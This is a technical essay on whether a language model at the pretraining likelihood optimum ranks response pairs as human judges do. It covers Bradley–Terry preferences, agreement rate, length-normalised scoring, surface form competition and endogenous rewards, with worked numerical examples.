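# When the optimum of likelihood pretraining agrees with pairwise preferences

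## Likelihood training, pairwise judgements and three kinds of agreement

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train the models behind chat assistants in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust a model until it gives high probability to a very large body of existing writing. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Later they adjust it again using human judgements, often comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one.

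Predicting text and pleasing a reader are different tasks, but they may overlap a good deal. People tend to write what they believe is true, useful or well put, so a perfect predictor of their writing might already rank answers much as readers do. Whether it does depends on what "a perfect predictor" and ranking "as readers do" mean, and each phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

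### What pretraining minimises

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens before it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the", where a good model puts a high probability on "sun" and much lower ones on unrelated words.

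The network's raw output is one real number for each vocabulary entry, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, "sun", "moon" and "table", and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probability of a whole response y of n tokens after a prompt x is then a product:

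Q(y | x) = Q(y₁ | x) × Q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the first token of a two-token response has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This product is exact because the chain rule of probability factors every distribution over sequences this way. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that fitting the next-token probabilities is therefore exact maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole texts.

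Pretraining goes through the corpus position by position and charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The preceding tokens always come from the corpus and never from the model's own output, a point that *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) makes explicit. So the objective measures how well the model continues other people's text, and only indirectly how good its own text is. The average charge over text u from the data distribution P is the cross-entropy of P and the model distribution Q:

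H(P, Q) = average, over u from P, of −log Q(u)

Suppose that a certain question gets the answer "yes" 80% of the time in the data and "no" 20% of the time, and that a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the cross-entropy is 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.592. A model with exactly the data's frequencies would score 0.500, which is the entropy of the data, and no model can go lower. The gap of 0.092 is the excess loss, and it equals the KL divergence from data to model, the expected log-ratio of the two distributions under the first of them:

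KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = 0.092

The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising this divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging the two distributions in the example gives 0.105. It also weights each error by how often the text occurs in the data. A model that gives zero probability to text that occurs has infinite divergence, while a large error on very rare text may add almost nothing.

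Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

### Pairwise judgements and the Bradley–Terry model

Judges do not always agree with each other, so a comparison between two responses has a probability attached: the share of judges who would choose the one over the other. The usual way to model these shares is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that

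probability of choosing y over y′ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a lead of 1 gives 0.731. The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) remark in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the predictions unchanged.

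The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong because it ties the probabilities for different pairs together. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), judges choose A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.7, so under Bradley–Terry they must choose A over C with probability 0.778. (Odds multiply: 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and 3.5/4.5 = 0.778.) Real judges may not do so. If 60% of a panel choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 60% choose C over A, no set of scores fits, because the three score differences must sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts instead from the log-odds of each pair, with Bradley–Terry as the special case where these log-odds are a difference of two separate scores.

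Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the special case from a model of how annotators choose. Each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the choice shares follow Bradley–Terry. A Gaussian distribution instead gives a slightly different curve, so the choice of curve is largely a matter of fit and convenience.

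Pukdee and colleagues instead give a condition on the data. If, for a given prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋, then Bradley–Terry holds with the score log(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)). They also prove a converse, that whenever Bradley–Terry holds, some process of this kind yields the same choice probabilities. Because the score depends on a ratio, a stock phrase that is equally common among preferred and rejected responses scores zero. A base model's log-probability has no such denominator, so it is high for the same phrase.

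### Scores, margins and two ways of keeping count

Comparing a language model with judges requires a score for each response and a set of response pairs. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) defines the terms for this comparison. A pair distribution is a distribution over triples, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A score S(x, y) is any real number that allows responses to the same prompt to be compared. The margin is S(x, y⁺) − S(x, y⁻), and the agreement rate is the probability, under the pair distribution, that the margin is positive. Li calls this rate pairwise reference alignment, a name that is apt in one respect, since the rate depends on the scoring rule and the pair distribution as well as the model. For example, pairs about mathematics set a different target from pairs about refusing dangerous requests.

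For a base model, the obvious choice is the log-likelihood score, log Q(y | x). The margin is then the log of a probability ratio, so a margin of log 2 means that the preferred response is twice as probable as the rejected one. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1, so long responses score low regardless of their quality. The length-normalised score divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, and the choice between the two scores can decide whether the model agrees with the judges. If the preferred response has four tokens with probability 0.5 each and the rejected response has two tokens with probability 0.4 each, the log-likelihood scores are −2.77 and −1.83, so the margin is −0.94 and the model disagrees with the judges. After normalisation, the scores are −0.69 and −0.92, so the margin is +0.22 and the model agrees.

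Normalisation has a price. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that nobody quite knows how to sample text from a length-normalised likelihood, so the normalised order may tell little about what the model would write. (They also count ties as agreement, where Li does not; with real models ties are rare enough for this to make little difference.)

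The agreement rate is easier to estimate. If a model orders 720 of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, the estimate is 0.72, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate between 0.677 and 0.763 with at least 95% confidence. Li, who applied the measure to the Qwen2.5 family of open models, warns that likelihood also reflects frequency, typical style, formatting and how text splits into tokens, and that a response can be more likely without being more useful, safer or more correct.

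The agreement rate is computed on response pairs fixed in advance, whereas win rate is the probability that a judge prefers a response sampled from the model to one sampled from another distribution, the anchor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They require an evaluation to increase with the judges' choice probability when each side has a single fixed response, and otherwise to weight each comparison by how often it arises from the prompt distribution, the model and the anchor. They prove that only win rate meets both requirements, up to an increasing transformation of the choice probabilities inside the average. The agreement rate fails the second requirement because the pairs may consist of responses that the model would almost never write. This is a fair objection to grading a chat assistant by its agreement rate, but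 it has less force when studying what a base model's probabilities contain, since the fixed pairs are then the object of interest.

### What it can mean to agree

Three different claims are called alignment with preferences, and a small example shows how they differ. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Judges choose between pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities from above (0.6, 0.7 and 0.778). In the corpus, writers answered this prompt with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, and a base model has learned these frequencies exactly. The logistic function of the model's log-likelihood margin for A over B is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.35), and the other pairs are calculated the same way.

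| Pair | Judges choose the first | Logistic of the model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| B against C | 0.700 | 0.583 |
| A against C | 0.778 | 0.615 |

Agreement in order holds because the model ranks A above B and B above C, as most judges do. If the majority decides which response counts as preferred, the agreement rate is 1. But if each label comes from a single judge and the three pairs are equally common, no score can achieve an agreement rate above (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.778)/3 = 0.693, because the judges disagree with each other.

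Order is enough for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that when a score is used to pick the best of several candidates, applying any increasing function to it leaves the pick unchanged, and that predicting calibrated choice probabilities is an additional and possibly harder task. But choice shares carry more information than order. A 51% majority and a 99% majority both put A above B, and anyone who wants to know how sure the judges are, or to trade a slight loss on one prompt against a large gain on another, needs to know the size of the majority.

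That stricter match is called agreement in probability, and the model does not achieve it here because its margins are too small on every pair. No single rescaling of the scores would correct this, since A against B needs a factor of about 3.0 and B against C needs about 2.5. To match the judges on all three pairs, the corpus would have had to contain the responses in the proportions 0.512, 0.341 and 0.146, and nothing in the example would lead writers to produce them in those proportions.

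The two objectives have different best generators, where a generator is the distribution over responses that the model samples from. Under the judges' preferences, the best generator always answers A. It beats the base model with probability 0.604, compared with 0.5 for the base model against itself, and under Bradley–Terry no other generator does better against any anchor. Under cross-entropy on the corpus, the best generator is the base model, whose response probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The generator that always answers A has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to B and C.

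This gap would not close even if the corpus contained the three responses in exactly the proportions that match the judges. The model would then agree with the judges in order and in probability, but always answering A would still beat it with probability 0.575. Likelihood training rewards a model for reproducing the whole spread of responses, whereas concentrating on the best response gives a higher win rate. Training on better text is not enough either. Zhang and Ranganath analyse likelihood training on only the responses that judges preferred when comparing two from the same model. By their formula, one perfect round of this training would raise the win rate over the original model in the example from 0.5 to 0.525, well short of 0.604. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps preference training from collapsing onto a single answer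 and changes its optimum.

How well a model orders pairs and how well it generates responses can also diverge during training. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate scoring model. Early on, the share of pairs ordered correctly and the win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting values, the share of correctly ordered pairs kept rising while the win rate fell. This evidence comes from one small model released in 2023, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem.

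### What "optimum" can mean

The phrase "a model that has done its task perfectly" is also ambiguous. If the model Q can be any distribution, cross-entropy is lowest when Q equals P, where the excess loss is zero. This optimum over all distributions is the easiest to prove things about, but no one has ever trained a model that reaches it.

An actual network can express only some distributions, and the likelihood optimum within that class is the member with the smallest KL divergence from the data. If the class contains P (realisability), the optimum is still P. Otherwise, it can misorder answers. For example, suppose two equally frequent prompts are answered "yes" 90% and 40% of the time, and no model in the class can tell them apart. The best model answers "yes" to both with probability 0.65, at an excess loss of 0.148. This reverses the order of the two answers for the second prompt, even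 though no model in the class has a lower loss. The same holds for models of judges. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true choice probabilities if the class contains them, and otherwise finds the closest member by KL divergence.

The model that training reaches can differ from the best model in its class, because it is fitted to a finite sample and optimisation may stop short of the minimum. If training in the crude class stops at 0.60 instead of 0.65, the excess loss is 0.154, of which 0.148 comes from the limits of the class and the rest from training. On a real model, one can measure at most the total. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a fitted network attains the global minimum, and they include the shortfall as a separate term throughout their analysis.

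In preference training, a trained model can fall far short of the ideal solution. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ideal solution to direct preference optimisation would order most of the training pairs correctly. But when they trained Pythia 2.8B with this method, by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially misordered.

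## What a model at the likelihood optimum says about a pair of responses

If pretraining used unlimited text from the data distribution P, the model could represent any distribution, and the optimiser found the minimum, then a short calculation would give the model's margin on any pair of responses. The calculation does not use the judges' opinions.

### From cross-entropy to the data's own frequencies

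For any text u that occurs in the data,

−log Q(u) = −log P(u) + log(P(u)/Q(u))

Averaging over P turns the left side into the cross-entropy and the two terms on the right into the entropy of the data and the KL divergence:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity as a proposition. Only the divergence depends on the model, and to find its smallest value, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(u)/P(u) and averaging over P gives

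−KL(P ‖ Q) = average of log(Q(u)/P(u)) ≤ average of (Q(u)/P(u) − 1) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the average of Q(u)/P(u) is the total probability that Q gives to texts in the data, which is at most 1. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q(u) = P(u) for every text in the data.

The chain rule breaks the divergence into one term per token position:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over positions t of the average, over prefixes from P, of KL(P(next token | prefix) ‖ Q(next token | prefix))

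No term can be negative. If the model class is unrestricted, every term can reach zero at once, because the next-token probabilities after one prefix can change without affecting those after any other. The minimiser is then the data's conditional distribution after each prefix. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) derives the optimum one context at a time in this way. For example, the best prediction after "The food was" is the corpus's distribution over the next word.

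Suppose a prompt has three two-word responses, A, B and C, which follow it in the data with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B share their first word, while C starts differently and its second word is then certain. In the data, the shared first word has probability 0.9, and after it A's second word has probability 0.667 and B's 0.333. A model that gives the shared word probability 0.8 and then splits evenly between A and B has response probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its cross-entropy is 0.986 and the entropy of the data is 0.898, so its excess loss is 0.088, of which 0.037 comes from the error on the first word and 0.051 from the error on the second. Only a model that gives the shared word 0.9 and then A's second word 0.667 removes both errors, and the product of those two probabilities is A's frequency, 0.6.

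*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares next-token models with energy-based models, which score a whole response and then normalise over all possible responses. It shows that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum loss, given unrestricted functions and a maximum response length. At that minimum, a next-token model's score for each token takes into account what can follow, contrary to the common criticism that next-token training is short-sighted. In the example, the 0.9 for the shared first word already sums over everything that can follow it. Tiny models of both kinds, small enough to compute the normalisation exactly, also converged to the same loss when trained on synthetic data. Blondel, Sander and colleagues attribute failures of planning to the difficulty of reaching the minimum. Their equivalence proof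 does not cover optimisation and approximation error, so it gives no estimate of how large those failures are.

### Prompts that the data never contain

An average over P takes no account of anything to which P gives zero probability. If a prompt never occurs, every distribution over its responses yields the same loss, and the optimum there is undetermined. A response that never follows a prompt which does occur is a different matter. Its probability at the optimum is exactly zero and its log-likelihood score is minus infinity, so it loses to any response that does occur and ties with any other that does not. (A softmax over finite logits gives every token some positive probability, so a real network can only approach this.)

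In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the network type behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then tested it on prompts outside the data, such as "abaa", which cannot begin any such string. The completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, trained with an extra loss term on helpful or on poisoned examples, reached the same minimal test loss but followed this rule at very different rates. The loss cannot explain differences among models that share it, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. The same must hold for pairs of responses, so the likelihood loss cannot explain why a model agrees or disagrees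 with judges on a prompt outside the data.

Reizinger and colleagues accept that the optimum is unique when every sequence has positive probability. Almost any string might turn up somewhere on the internet, so P might be zero almost nowhere. But the guarantee is weak in practice, because a model can be very close to the optimum and still rank two answers wrongly. Suppose a prompt makes up one billionth of the data and its two answers have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1. A model that swaps these frequencies raises its loss by less than two billionths, which is too little to notice.

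P is the distribution that generates the text, not a table of counts from a corpus. In a finite corpus most long prompts occur once or never, and an unrestricted model that minimised the loss on that corpus alone would give probability 1 to the recorded continuation of any prompt that occurs once. The maximum likelihood estimate still approaches P as the sample grows, provided that the model class contains P, by a consistency theorem given in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023).

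### The margin as a ratio of frequencies

For two responses to a prompt that does occur, the rest is substitution. At the optimum Q equals P, so the log-likelihood margin is

log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) = log(P(y⁺ | x)/P(y⁻ | x))

This is the log-ratio of the frequencies with which the two responses follow the prompt in the data. How common the prompt itself is makes no difference. The margin is positive exactly when the preferred response is the more frequent one, and so

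agreement rate at the optimum = probability, under the pair distribution, that P(y⁺ | x) > P(y⁻ | x)

The model no longer appears in this formula. Two developers who reached the optimum on the same data with different architectures would get the same agreement rate, and neither could improve it with more parameters, more passes over the data or more text from the same source. To improve it, they would need different data, different judges, different pairs or a different score. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) make the related point in *Surface Form Competition* that language models capture only what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is plausible. Whether judges prefer frequent text depends on why people wrote it, which is the subject of the next section.

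In the running example, let the judges follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Margin at the optimum | Logistic of the margin | Judges choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.269 |
| A against C | log 6 = 1.792 | 0.857 | 0.731 |
| B against C | log 3 = 1.099 | 0.750 | 0.881 |

The model's order is A, B, C and the judges' order is B, A, C. They differ only on A and B, so the agreement rate is 2/3 if the three pairs are equally common and the majority decides which response counts as preferred. For A and B, the likelihood score implies a probability of 0.667 for A, but the fraction of judges who choose it is only 0.269. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant cannot fix this, because the margin would still have the wrong sign. If each label comes from a single judge instead, the agreement rate is 0.627,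 compared with 0.781 for the judges' order.

The choice of pairs can greatly lower the agreement rate. Suppose someone builds the pairs by drawing two responses at random from the data and discarding pairs of identical responses. Then 67% of the pairs are A against B, 22% are A against C and 11% are B against C. The one pair the model gets wrong is now the most common, so the agreement rate under majority labels falls from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the model and the judges are the same.

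The agreement rate can fall as the loss falls. A poorly trained model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for A, B and C would order all three pairs as the judges do, with an excess loss of 0.208. Training it to the optimum removes that excess but lowers the agreement rate from 1 to 2/3.

### Adding or averaging log-probabilities

The discussion so far scores a response by its total log-likelihood. Dividing this score by the response's length can reverse the order of a pair, even at the exact optimum. Suppose one response has a log-probability of −4 over 2 tokens and another has −10 over 10 tokens. The short response has the higher total and occurs about 400 times as often in the data, but the long response has the higher mean per token, −1 against −2.

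Reporting the loss as an average per token, as developers usually do, does not settle which score is right. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) divides the identity above by T, the number of tokens in each text, so the divergence per token equals the cross-entropy per token minus the entropy per token. All its texts have the same length, so the division changes no comparison. When lengths differ, an average over all tokens in the corpus still divides the total loss by a single number. If the two responses above were the whole corpus, the loss would be 14/12 = 1.17 per token, whereas averaging the two length-normalised losses gives 1.5.

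Training on that second kind of average would weight each response by one over its length. The optimum would then change from P(y | x) to a distribution proportional to P(y | x)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the response. A model at this optimum would produce short responses more often than they occur in the data, and one would still have to choose between the sum and the mean of its log-probabilities.

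The objective determines the next-token probabilities but not how to combine them into a comparison of whole responses. The training loss never depends on which of two responses should rank higher. The sum of the token log-probabilities has the plainer meaning, since it orders responses by how often they occur. That is a good reason to use it for questions about frequency but a weaker one for questions about quality, because a careful ten-sentence answer will be rarer as an exact string than "I don't know".

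The arguments for using the mean have mostly been practical. Holtzman and colleagues found little explanation in earlier work for its success and offered two of their own. First, a softmax layer may give too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, an error that builds up over long responses. This error would disappear at the optimum. Second, the number of tokens may roughly track how improbable a response is regardless of the prompt, so dividing by length partly corrects for rare wording. This explanation would still apply at the optimum, though it depends on how the tokeniser splits text.

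They also proposed correcting directly for rare wording with a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). This score divides the probability of a response after the prompt by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is". At the optimum it is also a ratio of data frequencies, but it measures how much the prompt raises the frequency of a response, not how frequent the response is. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that is right for many different questions gets a lower score because it is common.

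Holtzman and colleagues compared the three scores on multiple-choice tests, where the correct option plays the part of the preferred response. These are the percentages of questions that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, got right:

| Test | Sum | Mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
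| OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

Each score does best on one test. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the mean does well on HellaSwag because the wrong endings, which an older language model wrote, are odd whatever precedes them. On ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, which the sum favours. If they are right, the best score depends on where a test's wrong options came from, and no theory of likelihood training could have predicted it.

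The choice between mean and sum also affects agreement with human preferences. Chen and colleagues tested Gemma-7B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on pairs from the Alpaca Farm dataset that several people had compared. The agreement rate was 55.6% with the mean, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and 39.1% with the sum, well below it.

### One meaning in several wordings

A judge usually prefers a response for what it says, but a language model assigns probability to exact strings. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model can put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is also right but is not an option. Because the probabilities of all strings must sum to 1, this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" may get a higher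 probability. They call this surface form competition. It can be severe even between near-synonyms. In another of their examples, GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −16 to the explanation that a bar closed because it was 3 AM, and about −20 to the equally good explanation that it was 3:30AM.

Even at the optimum, the model splits a meaning's probability among its wordings, because it gives each wording exactly its frequency in the data. A meaning that people express in many ways therefore has a low score in each of them. Suppose that in the running example A's 0.6 is divided equally among three wordings, while B is always worded the same way. B, at 0.3, now scores higher than each wording of A, at 0.2, although writers expressed A's meaning twice as often. In this example, the split makes the model agree with the judges on all three pairs, but the improvement has nothing to do with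 quality. With different judges, the same split could have lowered the agreement rate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. They work out that splitting probability among wordings cannot change which option wins when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.1 remains for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would reach only 0.45 and still lose.

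We can use this condition to test how much of a model's error comes from wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the probability on the listed options by including those options and worked examples in the prompt. With two examples, the split in probability between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models. But accuracy did not always improve, and it fell substantially for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Competition between wordings is therefore only part of the reason the most probable option is often wrong.

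The clearest evidence that wording matters in its own right comes from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). They trained a billion-parameter model on English web text and another on the same kind of text machine-translated into Spanish and back, which should change the phrasing but leave the facts much the same. On the original English tests, the model trained on the original wording scored 72.3% against the other's 70.0% on ARC-Easy, and 44.5% against 40.1% on HellaSwag. Janeiro and colleagues then gave every option up to six wordings and scored it by the most probable one. The gap shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and to a little over one point on HellaSwag, where the model trained on translated text now scored higher. Neither model is near its optimum, but the result is what we would expect from the formula for the margin, since rewording a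 corpus changes its frequencies even if it changes none of its facts.

Length normalisation did not solve the problem. In a companion comparison of an English and a Spanish model trained on the same material, the English model led on ARC-Easy by 5.3 points when answers were scored by summed log-probability, 8.0 by mean log-probability per token and 4.4 by PMI. When the models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, they were level.

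Scoring a meaning by its most likely wording can also give a different result from adding up the probabilities of all its wordings. If one meaning has three wordings at 0.2 each and another has a single wording at 0.3, the sum favours the first and the maximum favours the second. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model has a fact in any form. Recovering how often a meaning occurs in the data requires the sum, but nobody can list all the paraphrases of a response several paragraphs long. The condition that Wiegreffe and colleagues derived doesn't help with long responses either, because nearly all the probability lies on strings other than the two being compared.

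## When the frequency of text expresses preference

At the likelihood optimum, a model ranks two responses by how often each follows the prompt in the data. This ranking matches the judges' ranking if people write good answers more often than bad ones. The strongest argument for agreement also relies on an assumed formula for how much more often they do so.

### Writers who choose by value

Suppose that writers and judges share a measure of value, V(x, y), for each response y to a prompt x, and that writers produce responses with probability

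P(y | x) = exp(V(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

The temperature α is a positive number, and Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all responses to x, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log P(y | x) = V(x, y)/α − log Z(x)

The log-frequency of a response is then its value divided by α, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the margin at the likelihood optimum is the difference in their values divided by α. The model therefore ranks every such pair as the judges do.

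The model can rank responses as the judges do without matching their choice probabilities. It matches both only if writers and judges have the same temperature. If the judges follow a Bradley–Terry model with V as the score, they choose a response of value 2 over one of value 1 73.1% of the time. Between these two responses, writers with a temperature of 1 also produce the better one 73.1% of the time, but writers with a temperature of 0.5 produce it 88.1% of the time, and those with a temperature of 2 produce it 62.2% of the time. The order is right in all three cases.

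The formula describes people who aim for value but spread their choices. For any distribution π over responses,

average value under π + α × entropy of π = α log Z(x) − α KL(π ‖ P)

The divergence is smallest when π equals P, so the exponential rule is the only way of writing that maximises average value plus a bonus for variety, where α sets the size of the bonus.

### From logits to a reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text. A state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with that token added.

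They use the maximum-entropy version of the problem, which looks for the reward r that maximises

average reward of the demonstrations − the highest (average reward + α × entropy) that any policy can achieve

A policy is a rule for choosing the next token, and the demonstrations are the training texts. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving everything a huge reward.

To solve for the second term, define the soft Q-function q(s, a), with a small q to keep it apart from the model distribution Q. It is the reward for token a plus the most reward and entropy bonus obtainable afterwards. The best policy then chooses tokens by a softmax of q(s, a)/α, and the soft value of a state is

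W(s) = α log (sum over tokens a of exp(q(s, a)/α))

By definition q(s, a) = r(s, a) + W(s′), and turning this round gives r(s, a) = q(s, a) − W(s′). This is the inverse soft Bellman step. Every q-function corresponds to one reward function and the other way about, so one can search over q instead of r. For a demonstration with H tokens, the objective becomes

sum over h of (q(s_h, a_h) − W(s_{h+1})) − W(s₁)

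Nothing follows the last token, so the soft value after it is zero. Each remaining W(s_h) can therefore be grouped with q(s_h, a_h), the term for the token chosen in that state, which leaves the sum of q(s_h, a_h) − W(s_h). Each term in this sum is α times the log of the softmax probability of a_h, so the whole objective is α times the log-likelihood of the training text.

Hence Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues: the logits that minimise the next-token loss also solve this inverse reinforcement learning problem. Putting them through the inverse soft Bellman step gives each token an endogenous reward, meaning a reward computed from the model's own logits:

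r̂(s_h, a_h) = α log Q(a_h | s_h) + W(s_h) − W(s_{h+1})

When these rewards are summed over a response, each intermediate W appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes to

total reward of y = α log Q(y | x) + W(x)

This is the log-likelihood score times α, plus a constant for the prompt, so it ranks responses exactly as the log-likelihood score does.

For example, the two-word responses A, B and C from the previous section have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A and B share their first word. With α = 1, one set of logits that fits these frequencies is log 9 for the shared first word, log 2 for A's second word and 0 for the other words. The soft values are log 10 at the prompt, log 3 after the shared word and 0 after C's first word.

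| Response | Reward for first word | Reward for second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.099 | 0.693 | 1.792 (log 6) |
| B | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 (log 3) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 (log 1) |

The totals are the log-frequencies plus log 10. The rewards for single words are less meaningful. Adding 40 to both logits after the first word, which A and B share, does not change any probability or the next-token loss, but it lowers the reward for that word by 40 and raises the reward for each second word by 40.

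Li and colleagues used a different sum in their experiments, giving later tokens less weight. In some tests, they multiplied the reward of the h-th token by 0.95 to the power h − 1. The W terms then no longer cancel. With the extra 40, A's weighted total in the example is −0.24, which is below C's 0, although A is six times as frequent. The benchmark results therefore concern a variant of the derived score, and this variant can depend on features of the logits that likelihood training does not determine.

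Likelihood training allows this freedom because it doesn't penalize the size of the implied rewards. In an earlier paper, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) wrote an inverse reinforcement learning objective as the usual likelihood loss plus such a penalty, λ times the square of each token's implied reward. When λ is zero, the objective reduces to ordinary likelihood training, and shifting the logits by 40 doesn't change the loss. With a positive λ, the same shift would greatly increase the loss.

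### The same proof for any corpus

The proof of Proposition 1 does not use anyone's preferences. If someone swapped the frequencies of the best and worst answers in the corpus, the same steps would produce an endogenous reward that ranks them in the opposite order, and the writers of the altered corpus would again count as optimal. Any distribution that gives every response a positive probability has the exponential form if one defines V as α log P. The assumption has content only when V can be measured separately, as with the scores that explain the judges' choices.

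Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert is the entropy-regularised optimal policy for the true reward, and their theorems use this assumption to bound the error in the preferences they recover. For a base model, the assumption is an empirical claim about why millions of people wrote what they wrote, and the mathematics of next-token prediction gives no support for it.

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection about reasoning. They accept the derivation but object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically, a fault they call mimetic bias. To correct this, they sample several solutions, keep those whose endings pass a check, and reward agreement with what the remaining solutions have in common. The check adds information about correctness that the frequencies alone did not provide.

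### Cost, copying and mixed company

The simplest way for the assumption to fail is that good answers take work. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, build cost into their model of speakers, following a tradition in linguistics. Their speakers choose a text with probability proportional to the exponential of its information content, multiplied by a constant, minus its cost, where cost can be length or another measure of complexity. Put the judges' value in place of information, set the constant to 1, and consider two answers:

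| Answer | Value | Cost of writing | Value minus cost | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Quick | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |

Judges read the answers but don't have to write them, so their choices depend only on the answers' value. Under Bradley–Terry, they choose the careful answer with probability 0.881. The model's margin for the careful answer is −1, but it would have to be +2 to match that probability.

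The worse answer ranks higher whenever the extra effort of writing the better one outweighs its extra value. If the effort were known, one could add it back to the score. If every token took the same effort, this would mean adding a fixed bonus per token, which is different from dividing the score by length. But much of the effort in a careful answer goes into checking facts or working through a problem, which barely changes the token count.

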